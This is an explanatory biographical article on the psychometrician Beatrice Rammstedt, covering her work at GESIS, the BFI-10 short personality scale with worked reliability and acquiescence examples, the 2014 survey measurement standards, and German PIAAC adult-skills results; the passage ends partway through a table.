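# Beatrice Rammstedt: psychometrician and survey methodologist

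## Career, posts and the basics of psychological measurement

Beatrice Rammstedt is a German psychologist and survey methodologist. She develops short questionnaires that measure personality in large population surveys, including the ten-question BFI-10, and helps run GESIS, the Leibniz Institute for the Social Sciences, which has sites in Mannheim and Cologne. Her field is psychometrics, the science of measuring psychological characteristics such as abilities, traits and values. She also led Germany's part of PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills. In 2024 she was fourth of five authors on a paper about giving human personality questionnaires to AI language models.

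### Education and posts

Rammstedt studied psychology at the University of Bielefeld, with stays at Paris-Nanterre and the University of California, Berkeley. She received her doctorate from Göttingen in 2000 and completed her habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, at Mannheim in 2007. These details come from the University of Mannheim's *Prof. Dr. Beatrice Rammstedt* and match GESIS's *Staff* page. Neither biography gives the year she joined ZUMA, the Mannheim survey research centre that became part of GESIS. Her earliest dated role at the institute is managing PIAAC in Germany, which she has done since 2009 according to a library catalogue entry, KrimDok's *Rammstedt, Beatrice 1973-*.

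In 2011 she took up a chair in psychological assessment and survey design and methodology at the University of Mannheim and became head of the Survey Design and Methodology department at GESIS. German research institutes outside the universities often fill senior posts through such joint appointments, in which one person holds a university professorship and runs a department at the institute. When the department needed a new head, the University of Mannheim (2025) still combined the post with a professorship, this time in survey methodology, for an initial five years with the aim of tenure.

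Rammstedt was also deputy president of GESIS from 2015 to 2024. Until 2024 the president alone formed the executive board. A reform of the statutes that year enlarged it to three full-time members, and Rammstedt became vice president, alongside the president, Christof Wolf, and an administrative member, Jost Henze. The month is unclear, because the Leibniz-Gemeinschaft's *Stellungnahme zu GESIS* (2026), an official evaluation by the association to which the institute belongs, has her moving to the board in June 2024 in one passage and becoming vice president in October in another. Board members serve renewable five-year terms, so a term that began in 2024 would run until 2029. The evaluation, which the association's senate adopted in March 2026, mentions no change in the vice presidency, but warns that the president and the administrative member will retire at about the same time, before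 the next evaluation.

Outside the institute, Rammstedt sits on the scientific advisory board of Germany's "Decade of Literacy" and on the Council for Information Infrastructures, which deals with research data.

### GESIS and its survey methodology department

GESIS provides social scientists with data and with methods for collecting, preparing and archiving it. The federal and state governments fund it as research infrastructure, and it does its own research mainly to improve those services. In 2024 its income was about 42 million euros, of which 30 million was core public funding, and it had 379 staff at the end of the year. It offers researchers some 7,300 datasets, and they downloaded survey data about 86,000 times a year between 2022 and 2024. One of its most used surveys is ALLBUS, which has run every two years since 1980 with a random sample of the German population.

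The department that Rammstedt directed from 2011 to 2024 works mostly at the start of this process, before data collection. Researchers planning a survey can ask its staff to draw a random sample, and later to calculate weights that correct for groups who answered too rarely. Staff also review question wording and run cognitive pretests, in which trial respondents show how they understand a question, sometimes while a camera tracks their eye movements. According to GESIS's *Survey Design and Methodology (SDM)*, academics can also place their own questions in the GESIS Panel, a standing random sample of the population, for free unless they have project funding. The service that matters most for Rammstedt's own work is ZIS, an open repository of documented questionnaires and scales, which held 357 entries in July 2025.

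Independent reviewers visited GESIS in May 2025, about a year after Rammstedt had handed over her department. They rated the department "very good to excellent", as they did three of the six scientific departments in total, and noted that it had doubled its output of peer-reviewed articles since the previous evaluation. They described Rammstedt as its long-serving and very successful former head. The review is good evidence about the department, which has nearly fifty full-time positions, but less direct evidence about any one person in it. According to the Leibniz-Gemeinschaft, the reviewers also wanted GESIS to recruit more senior staff with experience outside the German-speaking countries.

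### What a psychometrician measures

Suppose a woman called Anna takes part in a survey about working life. The survey includes eight statements, such as "I finish what I start", which she marks on a rating scale from 1, "disagree strongly", to 5, "agree strongly". Each statement is an item, the smallest unit of a questionnaire. Anna's answers add up to 34, and the survey team records their average, 4.25, as her score for conscientiousness.

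Conscientiousness is one of the Big Five, the five broad dimensions that many psychologists use to describe personality. The other four are openness (curiosity and imagination), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (kindness and trust) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). The scheme grew out of statistical work on how people rate themselves and others. People who see themselves as tidy also tend to see themselves as reliable, for example, and grouping adjectives that go together in this way reduces a long list to a few clusters. Each person has a position on all five dimensions rather than belonging to a single type, and most people are near the middle of each. A questionnaire that combines the answers to several items into scores of this kind is called an inventory.

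Nobody can observe Anna's conscientiousness directly, and 4.25 is only an estimate of it. She may have misread one statement, or answered just after a bad day at work. Classical test theory, the oldest and simplest model in psychometrics, expresses this as

X = T + E

where X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. The true score is the average that Anna would obtain if she could answer the same items again and again under the same conditions, with no memory of her earlier answers. If that average were 3.9, the error in her score of 4.25 would be 0.35. In practice no one knows either number for a single person. Across many people, though, researchers can estimate how much of the variation in scores is error, and this is what reliability expresses:

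reliability = variance of T / variance of X

Reliability ranges from 0, where differences between people's scores are all random error, to 1, where they reflect only real differences.

The formula also shows how shortening a questionnaire lowers its reliability. If true scores in the population have a variance of 0.4, and the answer to any single item carries random error with a variance of 0.8, averaging eight answers divides the error variance by eight, to 0.1, and the reliability is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.80. With only two items, the error variance is 0.4 and the reliability falls to 0.50. The typical error in Anna's score doubles from about 0.3 of a point to about 0.6, which is a lot on a five-point scale.

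Random errors do less damage in a survey of thousands. They largely cancel out in the average of a large group, but they still pull correlations towards zero. If conscientiousness truly correlated at 0.30 with some perfectly measured outcome, the observed correlation would be about 0.27 with the eight-item scale and about 0.21 with the two-item scale. A very short scale can therefore be adequate for comparing large groups but a poor basis for a decision about Anna.

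Reliability concerns random error only. If Anna suspects that her employer will see the answers, she may overstate her diligence by the same amount every time, which would make her scores consistent but too high. An instrument is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and no single coefficient can establish this. A researcher might check whether the score agrees with a longer and better-tested questionnaire for the same trait, is fairly independent of scores for other traits, matches ratings by colleagues who know Anna, and predicts anything outside the questionnaire, such as missed deadlines.

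### The 2014 quality standards

Psychologists usually publish evidence of this sort along with a new test. Survey researchers in sociology and economics did so much less often, and users of a survey could rarely find out how well a set of questions measured anything. The German Data Forum (RatSWD), a council that advises the federal and state governments on research data, took up the problem at the end of 2010 and set up a working group chaired by Rammstedt in November 2012. The result was a twelve-author paper, *Qualitätsstandards zur Entwicklung, Anwendung und Bewertung von Messinstrumenten in der sozialwissenschaftlichen Umfrageforschung* (quality standards for developing, using and judging measuring instruments in social surveys; Rammstedt, Beierlein et al., 2014).

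The paper is mainly for people who develop instruments and people who choose among them or analyse the resulting data. It is also meant for readers of the findings, including politicians, who need to judge how far they can rely on a result. An "instrument" here is whatever captures one phenomenon, whether a single question, a set of items or a test task. The standards therefore do not cover the questionnaire as a whole. The paper starts from the idea of total survey error, which divides survey errors into faults of representation (the wrong people answered) and faults of measurement (the answers do not capture the intended thing). The standards deal only with measurement, so they do not cover the sample.

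There are six standards, with 39 guiding questions that a reader can use as a checklist.

1. Developers state the purpose of the instrument and document how they built it. They should reuse existing instruments where they can and justify any new one. Anyone who translates an instrument or changes it substantially has to test it again.
2. They spell out how users should interpret the scores, and give evidence for that interpretation.
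3. They check for features of the method that push answers in one direction, such as wording, answer format or the difference between a telephone interview and a web form. A cognitive pretest is the minimum.
4. They test reliability by at least one method, explain the choice of method, and report and assess the result.
5. They provide fixed instructions for collecting and scoring the answers, so that different people would use the instrument in the same way.
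6. They report how long the instrument takes, whether it could burden respondents, and when someone last tested it. As a rule, such evidence should be no more than eight years old.

The authors go further than the everyday definition of validity by applying the term only to a particular interpretation or use of an instrument's scores, not to the instrument itself. For example, a researcher who treats agreement with the item "I am proud to be a German" as a sign of national pride has to show that it does not indicate nationalism instead. One of the guiding questions is whether the evidence comes from the same population as the one to which the interpretation will apply. Good results with German adults would not by themselves justify using a scale on children or any other new kind of respondent.

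Since nobody can observe true scores, researchers have to measure the same characteristic more than once to estimate reliability. Rammstedt and colleagues list four ways: giving the instrument to the same people twice, using two equivalent instruments, splitting the items into halves, or examining how strongly all the items correlate with one another. Only the first two work for a single question, and each has a weakness. If a respondent's score differs after three months, the instrument may be imprecise or the respondent may have changed. With the second method, it is hard to write two questions that are truly equivalent.

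The standards mostly require disclosure. They set no minimum value for reliability, and a developer with a weak result can satisfy the fourth standard by reporting it and stating how it limits the instrument's use. That seems a sensible choice for a field in which the usual problem was a complete lack of evidence, and the standards come with a warning against applying them mechanically. An instrument can still meet all six on paper and measure rather poorly, so users have to read the documentation.

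The sixth standard bears directly on Rammstedt's own instruments. It favors the shorter of two instruments of equal quality, because interview time is expensive and a population survey has to cover many subjects. A footnote refers to a set of short psychological scales that GESIS had developed with the German Institute for Economic Research. Equal quality is hard to achieve, since dropping items normally lowers reliability, as in Anna's case. How much reliability a particular short scale loses can only be determined from data.

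### The Alfred Binet Prize

Rammstedt received the 2023 Alfred Binet Prize from the German Psychological Society. Named after the French psychologist who developed the first practical intelligence test, the prize honours work that improves the quality of psychological assessment. The test publisher Hogrefe funds it with 2,500 euros. The University of Mannheim's *Beatrice Rammstedt Receives the Alfred Binet Prize for Promoting Quality* reports that the jury chose her for developing instruments that measure psychological traits, and for doing much to make those traits visible and get researchers to measure them in disciplines other than personality psychology. The announcement from her institute, GESIS, singles out her very short instruments, the product of about two decades of work. She accepted the prize in Salzburg, at a conference on personality psychology and psychological assessment.

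The jury rewarded how widely the work could be used at least as much as its precision. Sociologists and economists who would never have had room for a 44-item personality inventory could now measure personality in their surveys.

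## Validation studies: measuring personality with ten questions

The Big Five Inventory (BFI), which John, Donahue and Kentle wrote at Berkeley in 1991, was too long for most surveys. Its 44 items are short phrases, and respondents rate how well each one describes them. Rammstedt translated it into German and tested the translation for her unpublished 1997 diploma thesis at Bielefeld. The BFI was already short for a personality questionnaire. The best-known Big Five questionnaire, the NEO-PI-R, has 240 items and divides each dimension into six narrower facets, such as trust and modesty within agreeableness.

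### From 44 items to ten

Rammstedt, Koch and colleagues (2004), in *Entwicklung und Validierung einer Kurzskala* (on developing and testing a short scale), presented a scale for surveys with only one item per dimension. Each item contained several adjectives, because a dimension like extraversion covers sociability, talkativeness, assertiveness and more. Respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale between two described extremes. In small pretests with a five-point scale, too many people had placed themselves at the flattering end.

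The main study had 281 respondents, whom 25 helpers recruited among their acquaintances around Giessen. The single items correlated at 0.64 on average with the matching scales of a 21-item version of the BFI. Among the roughly 200 respondents who also answered questions about their jobs, conscientiousness correlated with self-rated performance at 0.26 when one item measured it and at 0.33 with the 21-item version. Sixty people answered the single items again about six weeks later, and their two sets of answers correlated at 0.74 on average, compared with 0.76 for the 21-item version.

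That is remarkably good for single questions, but it may be inflated. Respondents took about four minutes over the five items, and Rammstedt and colleagues suspected, partly from respondents' comments, that people had remembered their earlier answers. Answers also leaned further towards the socially desirable end than on the longer questionnaires.

Ten simple statements were quicker to answer than five complicated ones. In *Measuring personality in one minute or less*, Rammstedt and John (2007) made the BFI-10 by picking two of the 44 BFI items for each dimension. One item had to describe the high end of the dimension and the other the low end, and both had to be central to the dimension without repeating each other. The English and German versions had to use the same items, which made the scale suitable for cross-cultural research and gave some protection against choosing items that looked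 good only because of quirks in one sample. Where these rules left a choice, Rammstedt and John preferred items that correlated strongly with the full BFI scale for their own dimension and weakly with the other four.

| Dimension | Item describing the high end | Item describing the low end (reverse-keyed) |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | is outgoing, sociable | is reserved |
| Agreeableness | is generally trusting | tends to find fault with others |
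| Conscientiousness | does a thorough job | tends to be lazy |
| Neuroticism | gets nervous easily | is relaxed, handles stress well |
| Openness | has an active imagination | has few artistic interests |

Suppose Anna, the respondent in the survey about working life, gives "does a thorough job" a 4 and "tends to be lazy" a 2, on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The second item is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates a low level of the trait, so the researcher subtracts the answer from 6 before averaging:

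conscientiousness = (4 + (6 − 2)) / 2 = 4.0

Anna's score is slightly below the average of 4.15 in a random sample of German adults, even though it looks high. The score is also coarse, because two five-point answers allow only nine different results. One more point on the laziness item would have lowered Anna's score by half a point. Anyone who uses existing data should also check the direction of the answer scale. In GESIS's *BFI-10 English Items*, a version taken from a 2005 international survey, 1 means strong agreement and 5 means strong disagreement, so the scoring rule above would reverse every result.

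### Results from students and from the general population

The 2007 study compared the ten-item BFI-10 with the 240-item NEO-PI-R in a German student sample. Matching scales correlated at 0.79 for extraversion, 0.71 for neuroticism, 0.70 for conscientiousness, 0.65 for agreeableness and 0.61 for openness. Correlations between scales for different traits averaged −0.01, but this slightly understates the overlap between traits because positive and negative values cancel out. For instance, extraversion on one questionnaire and neuroticism on the other correlated at about −0.3.

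A survey scale has to work for people who, unlike students, are not used to filling in questionnaires. In *Eine kurze Skala zur Messung der fünf Dimensionen der Persönlichkeit* (a short scale for measuring the five dimensions of personality), Rammstedt, Kemper and colleagues (2012) therefore tested the BFI-10 on two samples of German adults. The first was a random sample of 1,134 people, interviewed face to face. The second was a quota sample of 539 people, chosen to match the population in sex, age, education and region, and 338 of them answered again six to ten weeks later. Three quarters of the interviewees finished the ten items within 108 seconds. The journal version, *A Short Scale for Assessing the Big Five Dimensions of Personality* (Rammstedt, Kemper and colleagues, 2013), gives an average of about one minute.

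A principal component analysis of the random sample, which groups items by how closely the answers to them go together, sorted all ten items into the five expected pairs. The weakest item was "has an active imagination", with loadings (roughly, correlations with each group) of 0.54 on openness and 0.45 on extraversion. A single sample cannot show that such a structure is stable. Rammstedt, Roemer and Lechner later examined it across 16 samples from eight large German surveys in *Consistency of the Structural Properties of the BFI-10* (2023).

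The scores also correlated with other answers much as earlier research would suggest. People higher in neuroticism were less satisfied with their lives (−0.29) and reported more psychological impairment (0.35). Conscientious people were less likely to admit travelling without a ticket (−0.24) or stealing (−0.22), and open people had spent more years at school (0.24) and were more politically active (0.27). These correlations are modest, as one would expect when only two items measure each trait. The correlation of 0.35 between agreeableness and trust in other people is weaker evidence, because one of the two agreeableness items is itself about trust.

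*The 10-Item Big Five Inventory* (Rammstedt, 2007) had already provided norms from another representative sample of German adults, so users could compare their respondents with people of the same sex, age or education. The differences between these groups matched those in earlier studies.

The retest results were much less reassuring. In the quota sample, scores from the two tests correlated at 0.62 for openness, 0.59 for extraversion and for conscientiousness, 0.50 for agreeableness and 0.49 for neuroticism. These correlations were lower overall than those from the 2007 students. Rammstedt and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that research on groups needs a correlation of about 0.60, and acknowledge that neuroticism and agreeableness fall short. Strictly, extraversion and conscientiousness also fall just below it.

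### The dispute over two-item scales

Rammstedt and Beierlein (2014), in *Can't we make it any shorter?*, took up the limits of personality assessment and how to overcome them. Critics of very short scales have two complaints: two items are too unreliable, and they leave out much of a broad trait. The usual way to quantify the first is the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of a scale from the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

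reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If items correlate at 0.30 on average, which is plausible for a broad trait, the reliability of an eight-item scale is 2.4 / 3.1, or about 0.77. For two items, it is 0.6 / 1.3, or about 0.46. By this measure, more than half of the variation in two-item scores is noise.

Correlations with the NEO-PI-R facets show which parts of each trait the BFI-10 captures best. Its agreeableness scale correlated at 0.64 with the trust facet but at only 0.22 with modesty. Its openness scale correlated at 0.58 with fantasy, 0.56 with aesthetics, 0.33 with interest in ideas, and just 0.09 with openness about values. The openness scale mainly reflects the topics its two items mention, so a political scientist who finds no link between BFI-10 openness and moral attitudes has learned little about whether openness in the wider sense matters. For 27 of the 30 facets, the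 highest correlation was with the BFI-10 scale for the right dimension. The three exceptions (modesty, competence and values) are also exceptions with the full BFI, so shortening is not the only cause of these gaps.

Defenders of short scales can argue that reliability estimates based on correlations between items are misleading when the items were deliberately chosen to differ, and that retest correlations suit such scales better. They can also argue that surveys compare groups, not individuals, so more error in each person's score is acceptable.

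The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that items are interchangeable measures of the same thing, and treats any difference in their content as error. If Rammstedt and John had paired "does a thorough job" with "works carefully", the two might have correlated at 0.60, and the formula would have given a reliability of 0.75. The scale would have looked much more reliable but covered less of conscientiousness. The rules for choosing the BFI-10 items favored breadth in this trade-off.

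The five retest correlations from the quota sample average 0.56, only slightly better than 0.46. Real change in the weeks between tests may have lowered them, and memory of earlier answers may have raised them. Taken at face value, they imply that a true correlation of 0.30 with another variable would shrink to 0.21 for neuroticism and 0.24 for openness. Both would still be clearly distinguishable from zero in a sample of 1,134, but a larger sample would not bring them closer to 0.30.

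The best evidence that this loss can be tolerable comes from outside Rammstedt's group. In *Comparative Validity of Brief to Medium-Length Big Five and Big Six Personality*, Thalmayer, Saucier and Eigenhuis (2011) gave several personality questionnaires to 227 American undergraduates and obtained their transcripts and disciplinary records six to nine months later. They compared how well long and short versions predicted these outcomes. A brief version of the BFI did "surprisingly well", and extra length made little difference across the questionnaires. Predicting official records is a harder test than correlating one set of self-descriptions with another. Still, with 227 students, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.13 in either direction, so the study could easily have missed moderate losses. Students are also the group in which short scales have looked best. In *Short forms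 do not fall short*, Rammstedt, Lechner and Danner (2021) compared three short forms and reached a similar conclusion.

The argument about groups holds for averages, because individual errors mostly cancel out. But survey researchers do more than compare means, and two other common uses of the scores are more demanding.

One is to treat personality as a control variable. Suppose income and health each correlate at 0.50 with conscientiousness and have no other connection. They will then correlate with each other at 0.25, and controlling for a perfect measure of conscientiousness would remove that correlation entirely. Controlling for a measure with a reliability of 0.50 leaves a correlation of about 0.14, which a researcher could easily mistake for a direct link between income and health. More respondents would not help here either, and would make the spurious link look more certain.

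The other is to follow people over time. *The Big Five Personality Dimensions in Large-Scale Surveys* (Rammstedt, Roemer and colleagues, 2023) describes 25 German surveys that measure all five dimensions with a validated instrument, and most of them interview the same respondents repeatedly. The GESIS Panel has measured personality every year. A change in a person's score is harder to measure than the score itself, because the difference contains the errors from both occasions, while most of the stable trait cancels out. If a scale has a reliability of 0.60 and people's true scores correlate at 0.80 between two waves, the reliability of the change is only about 0.23. Averages for large groups can still show a trend, but a list of the respondents who changed most would be mostly noise.

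The scale's developers appropriately describe it as only a "rough measurement" of individual personality (Rammstedt, Kemper and colleagues, 2014, *Big Five Inventory (BFI-10)*).

### Respondents who agree with everything

Averaging over many people removes random error, but it does not remove a habit that is more common in one group than in another. One such habit is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever they say. Take a respondent called Ben, who answers 4 to all ten items. Ben has claimed to be both thorough and lazy, and both relaxed and easily nervous. If every item described the high end of its dimension, Ben would score 4 on all five and seem to have an unusually strong personality all round. The BFI-10 has one reverse-keyed item in each pair, so the calculation for every dimension is

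(4 + (6 − 4)) / 2 = 3

and Ben ends up in the middle of the scale. This is not necessarily right, since Ben may in fact be very conscientious, but at least the habit of agreeing has not pushed the score up.

The same design has an awkward side effect on the correlations between items. Write T for a person's true level of conscientiousness and A for the tendency to agree, both measured from the average. The answer to the thoroughness item is then T + A plus random error, and the answer to the laziness item, once reversed, is T − A plus random error. In the average of the two, A cancels out. In their covariance, which expresses how far the two answers rise and fall together, it does not:

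covariance = variance of T − variance of A

The more people differ in acquiescence, the less the two items correlate. With a variance of 0.4 for T, 0.1 for A and 0.8 for the random error in each answer, the items correlate at 0.23. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives a reliability of 0.38 for the pair, although the actual reliability of the averaged score is 0.50. Two items that both describe the high end would correlate at 0.38 and appear to have a reliability of 0.56, but part of that consistency would come from acquiescence. This gives defenders of the BFI-10 another reason to distrust internal consistency as a measure of its reliability.

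It also complicates comparisons between groups. If people in one group differ more in acquiescence than people in another, the five dimensions will look less distinct in the first group even when personality has the same structure in both. Education is an obvious variable to check. In *The measurement equivalence of Big Five factor markers* (2010), Rammstedt, Goldberg and Borg studied whether Big Five items work the same way for people with more and less schooling. Rammstedt and Kemper followed this in 2011 with a paper on possible causes of what they called "the educational bias".

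Balanced items let a researcher estimate and remove acquiescence. The researcher averages a person's ten answers before reversing any of them. Each dimension has one item from each end, so the person's traits roughly cancel, and an average well above 3 indicates a habit of agreeing. Ben's average is 4. Subtracting it from each answer leaves ten zeros, because his answers contain no usable information about his personality. Rammstedt, Kemper and Borg (2013), in *Correcting big five measurements for acquiescence*, examined correction in 18 countries, where it matters for any claim that one nation is more conscientious or more open than another. A single number per person may still be too simple. Danner and Rammstedt argued in 2016 that agreeing with negations differs from accepting inconsistency, so two people could have the same average for different reasons.

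If respondents agree indiscriminately because statements are hard to understand, simpler language should help prevent it. Rammstedt, Roemer and Lechner (2023) tested this in a survey experiment, *Do simpler item wording and response scales reduce acquiescence in personality inventories?* A related study by Rammstedt, Roemer, Danner and Lechner (2022) has its conclusion in the title: *Don't Keep It Too Simple: Simplified Items Do Not Improve Measurement Quality*. Survey designers therefore cannot count on plain wording to make personality scores more accurate, and still have good reason to include reverse-keyed items.

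## Population surveys: adult skills and personality in PIAAC

PIAAC, the OECD's Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies, tests how well adults read, calculate and solve problems. It is the adult counterpart to PISA, the OECD's study of 15-year-olds. The OECD started PIAAC in 2008 and repeats it about every ten years. More than 160,000 people in 31 countries took part in the second cycle, according to the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2025). This cycle was the first to include a personality questionnaire, so researchers can compare how people describe themselves with their test results.

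### How PIAAC tests adults at home

*PIAAC 2023. Grundlegende Kompetenzen Erwachsener im internationalen Vergleich* (basic skills of adults in international comparison), the German report on the second cycle by Rammstedt, Gauly and colleagues (2024), describes tests of literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving. Adaptive problem solving means reaching a goal while the situation changes. The tasks imitate everyday life. In one of the easiest reading tasks, respondents find out from a bank's text message how long a code is valid. In one of the hardest problem-solving tasks, they steer a simulated boat around islands in a shifting wind.

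Suppose the sample includes Anna. An interviewer comes to her home and spends about 50 minutes asking about her education, work and daily life. She then works through the tasks alone on a tablet, with no time limit. This takes about 75 minutes on average in Germany. The interviewer can help with the tablet but not with the tasks. Anna gets tasks from only two of the three domains, and the software mostly matches their difficulty to her performance so far.

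A statistical model then places people and tasks on the same scale from 0 to 500. Someone with a score of 200 has a 67% chance of solving a task of difficulty 200, and a better chance with easier ones. Most levels on the scale are 50 points wide, and anyone who scores below 226 (Level 1 or lower) counts as having low skills. Because Anna saw only some of the tasks, her score is uncertain, so the data contain ten plausible values for her in each domain instead of a single score. Like Rammstedt's short questionnaires, PIAAC is therefore better at describing populations than individuals.

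### The German team and the international consortium

A large international consortium under the American testing organisation ETS designs PIAAC, develops the tests and software, checks each country's work and calculates the scores. National teams carry out the survey under the consortium's rules, and an independent panel also reviews every country's data before publication. Rammstedt is a member of the consortium, and she and Anouk Zabal led the GESIS team responsible for the German study. The German sample and report are much more directly her team's work than the tests and scoring are.

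For most of the survey, national teams translated the material and linguists checked the result. The German team selected 11,200 people aged 16 to 65 from local population registers, regardless of their nationality or knowledge of German. GESIS hired the survey company Kantar Public for the interviews, and specially trained interviewers conducted them between September 2022 and May 2023. Of the people selected, 4,793 took part, including 118 who knew too little German for the test. These 118 answered six short questions in another language instead, and the consortium estimated their skills from the answers.

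The response rate was 45%, below the required minimum of 50% but high compared with other countries, where it ranged from 27% to 73%. Paying respondents is one way to raise it. Pforr and colleagues (2015), with Rammstedt as the last author, used ten experiments to examine whether earlier findings on such incentives also hold for face-to-face surveys in Germany. Rammstedt also co-wrote a 2020 comparison of how 17 large German surveys monitor their fieldwork. *PIAAC Germany 2023* (Zabal, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives a full technical account of the German study.

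After the interviews, weighting brought the sample very close to official statistics on age, sex, schooling, country of birth, employment and region. But weighting cannot correct for differences that those statistics do not record, such as reading skill. If weak readers refused to take part more often than good readers with the same schooling, the German average would still be somewhat too high.

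### German results in 2012 and 2023

About 5,500 people in Germany took part in the first cycle.

| | Germany 2012 | OECD average 2012 | Germany 2023 | OECD average 2023 | Germany 2023, comparable with 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 270 | 273 | 266 | 260 | 270 |
| Numeracy | 272 | 269 | 273 | 263 | 277 |
| Adaptive problem solving | not tested | not tested | 261 | 251 | – |
| Adults with low literacy | 17% | – | 22% | 26% | 20% |

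The last column leaves out the people who answered only the six short questions, because the first cycle had no scores for this group. On that basis, average literacy did not change. The 5-point increase in numeracy is not statistically significant. The standard error of the 2023 average is only 0.7, so a difference of that size would normally be significant, but the two cycles used partly different tasks, which makes the comparison less certain.

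Germany's position relative to other countries is harder to interpret. In 2012 its literacy score was 3 points below the average of the OECD countries in the first round of testing. Countries with lower scores joined in later rounds and the average fell to 266, which put Germany above it although Germany's own score had not changed. Its 6-point lead in 2023 also depends partly on which other countries took part and how they scored. Eleven of the 27 countries in both cycles had significantly lower literacy scores in the second.

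Rammstedt told the University of Mannheim that adult skills in Germany had remained stable, unlike those of schoolchildren in international studies. The average did remain stable, but the shares of adults below Level 1 and at the top two levels in literacy each rose by 4 percentage points. In 2023, the weakest tenth of adults in Germany scored no more than 180 points, compared with 185 across the OECD, and the strongest tenth scored at least 335, compared with 325. The University of Hamburg's *Adults with low literacy skills in Germany* (2025) gives slightly different figures for low literacy, 18% in 2012 and 20% in 2023, and describes this as stable, while Rammstedt and colleagues describe it as a slight increase.

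The population also changed between 2011 and 2021. The share of people aged 16 to 65 who were born abroad rose from 17% to 21%, and the share qualified to enter higher education rose from 31% to 41%. In 2023, people born abroad scored 70 points lower in literacy than people born in Germany. If the gap had been 70 points throughout, the increase in their share alone would have lowered the average by about 3 points, so other changes probably offset it. In fact, the gap about doubled over the decade. Much of it is related to language, since it halves when the analysis accounts for factors such as whether German was a person's first language. PIAAC in Germany tests literacy in German, so someone with a low score may read well in another language.

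### Following the same people over time

A single round of PIAAC can show how skills differ between groups, but not why. In Germany, people with jobs scored about 35 points higher than unemployed people, the largest gap in any participating country. Good readers may find work more easily, and work may keep reading skills in practice. Adults aged 55 to 65 scored 24 points lower in literacy than those aged 16 to 24, which could reflect ageing or differences in schooling.

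A second round helps a little, because researchers can compare people born in the same years. People born between 1957 and 1977 had lower literacy in 2023 than the same cohorts had a decade earlier. This still does not prove that literacy declines with age, since researchers tested different people in each round and migration had changed the make-up of each cohort.

To see how individuals change, researchers have to test the same people again. This was the purpose of PIAAC-L, which followed up the German participants of 2012 in three waves between 2014 and 2016 and included another skills test. In a related longitudinal paper, Wicht, Durda and colleagues (2021), with Rammstedt among the authors, concluded that low literacy in adulthood is "not set in stone". Studies like this need to allow for regression to the mean. Some people who score 200 had an unlucky day. If the population average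 is 270 and the test has a reliability of 0.85, people who scored 200 will average about 210 on the next test even if nobody has learned anything:

expected score = 270 − 0.85 × (270 − 200) = 210.5

The other difficulty is that people drop out. Martin, Lechner, Kleinert and Rammstedt (2021) found in two longitudinal surveys that literacy predicted who would refuse to take part again. Suppose a fifth of the sample are weak readers who average 190 and the rest average 290, for an overall average of 270. If half of the weak readers leave and everyone else stays, the average rises to about 279 even though no one reads any better. Comparing only people who took both tests avoids this mistake, but the results then describe only the people who stayed.

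A follow-up survey has earlier test scores for people who refuse, which analysts can use to correct the results. In a new survey, such as PIAAC in 2023, nobody knows how well the people who refused can read. The finding on refusal is therefore a reason to take the 45% response rate seriously, even though the weighted sample resembles the population.

### Choosing fifteen personality items

For the second cycle, the OECD also wanted to measure "social and emotional skills", and used the Big Five as a stand-in. The label is a little misleading, since respondents rate themselves rather than take a skills test. *Going Global* (Rammstedt, Roemer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the OECD chose the questionnaire. The OECD convened an expert panel and ran national and international pilot studies with the BFI-2, the 60-item successor to the BFI. The full version, the 30-item BFI-2-S and the 15-item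 BFI-2-XS explained similar amounts of the variation in outcomes relevant to PIAAC.

Because time was still short, the OECD at first planned to measure only conscientiousness and openness, with six items each. For the main study, it decided to cover all five dimensions with the BFI-2-XS. Of the 28 countries that took up the personality module, 12, including Germany, used the 30-item version.

The BFI-2 divides each dimension into three facets, and the BFI-2-XS has one item for each. Extraversion, for example, consists of sociability, assertiveness and energy level. This is better coverage than the BFI-10 can offer with two items per dimension. The third item also has a technical advantage. Write a, b and c for the correlations of the three items with the underlying trait. If the items have nothing else in common, the correlations between them are

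r₁₂ = ab, r₁₃ = ac, r₂₃ = bc

and therefore a² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃. If the three observed correlations are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.20, then a is 0.6, b is 0.5 and c is 0.4. With two items there is only one equation, ab = r₁₂, and no way to tell which item is the better measure. Three items are just enough to estimate the model for one dimension, but they leave no spare information with which to test it.

### Thirty-nine language versions

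Because small shifts in meaning matter a great deal in a personality item, the consortium had these items translated centrally rather than by each country. Translators revised existing translations for 15 of the 24 languages. For the other nine, two professionals translated the items independently and a third merged the results. National teams then reviewed the versions for their countries.

The French team objected to an existing translation of "I can be cold and uncaring" that came closer to "disdainful and contemptuous". Fewer people would agree with the harsher wording, so the French would have seemed kinder than others only because of the translation. The team replaced it with words meaning "indifferent" and "insensitive".

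Nearly 30,000 people answered the items in a field trial, and the consortium looked for answers that departed from the international pattern. After the trial, 13 of the 39 versions changed. In Finnish, "I tend to be quiet" had become the stronger "I am usually quiet", so the team changed it to "I am often quiet".

Rammstedt and colleagues consider the effort worthwhile and report that the scales work well, but acknowledge that the versions have "not yet been fully validated". Careful translation makes comparisons between countries more credible, but it does not prove that equal scores in, say, Chile and Finland mean the same thing. More evidence from outside researchers would also be useful, because Rammstedt's co-authors include the two developers of the BFI-2 and she edits the journal that published the paper, though she declares that she took no part in its review.

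### Personality, skills and life outcomes

Rammstedt, Lechner and Danner reviewed earlier surveys from several countries for the OECD in *Beyond literacy* (2024). They found that the Big Five were consistently associated with education, employment, earnings, health and life satisfaction, and improved on predictions from measures of cognitive ability alone. Such an improvement can be real but small. For example, if earnings correlated at 0.40 with literacy and at 0.15 with conscientiousness, and the two predictors were uncorrelated, literacy alone would explain 16% of the variance in earnings and both together about 18%.

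The 2023 data give a clearer idea of size. The OECD's *How do social and emotional skills matter for education and cognitive skills?* compares people who differ by one standard deviation on a trait, after adjusting for age, sex, parents' education, immigrant background and family situation:

| Trait | Years of education | Literacy points |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.4 | +6 |
| Emotional stability (low neuroticism) | +0.2 | +3 |
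| Conscientiousness | +0.1 | varies in direction between countries |

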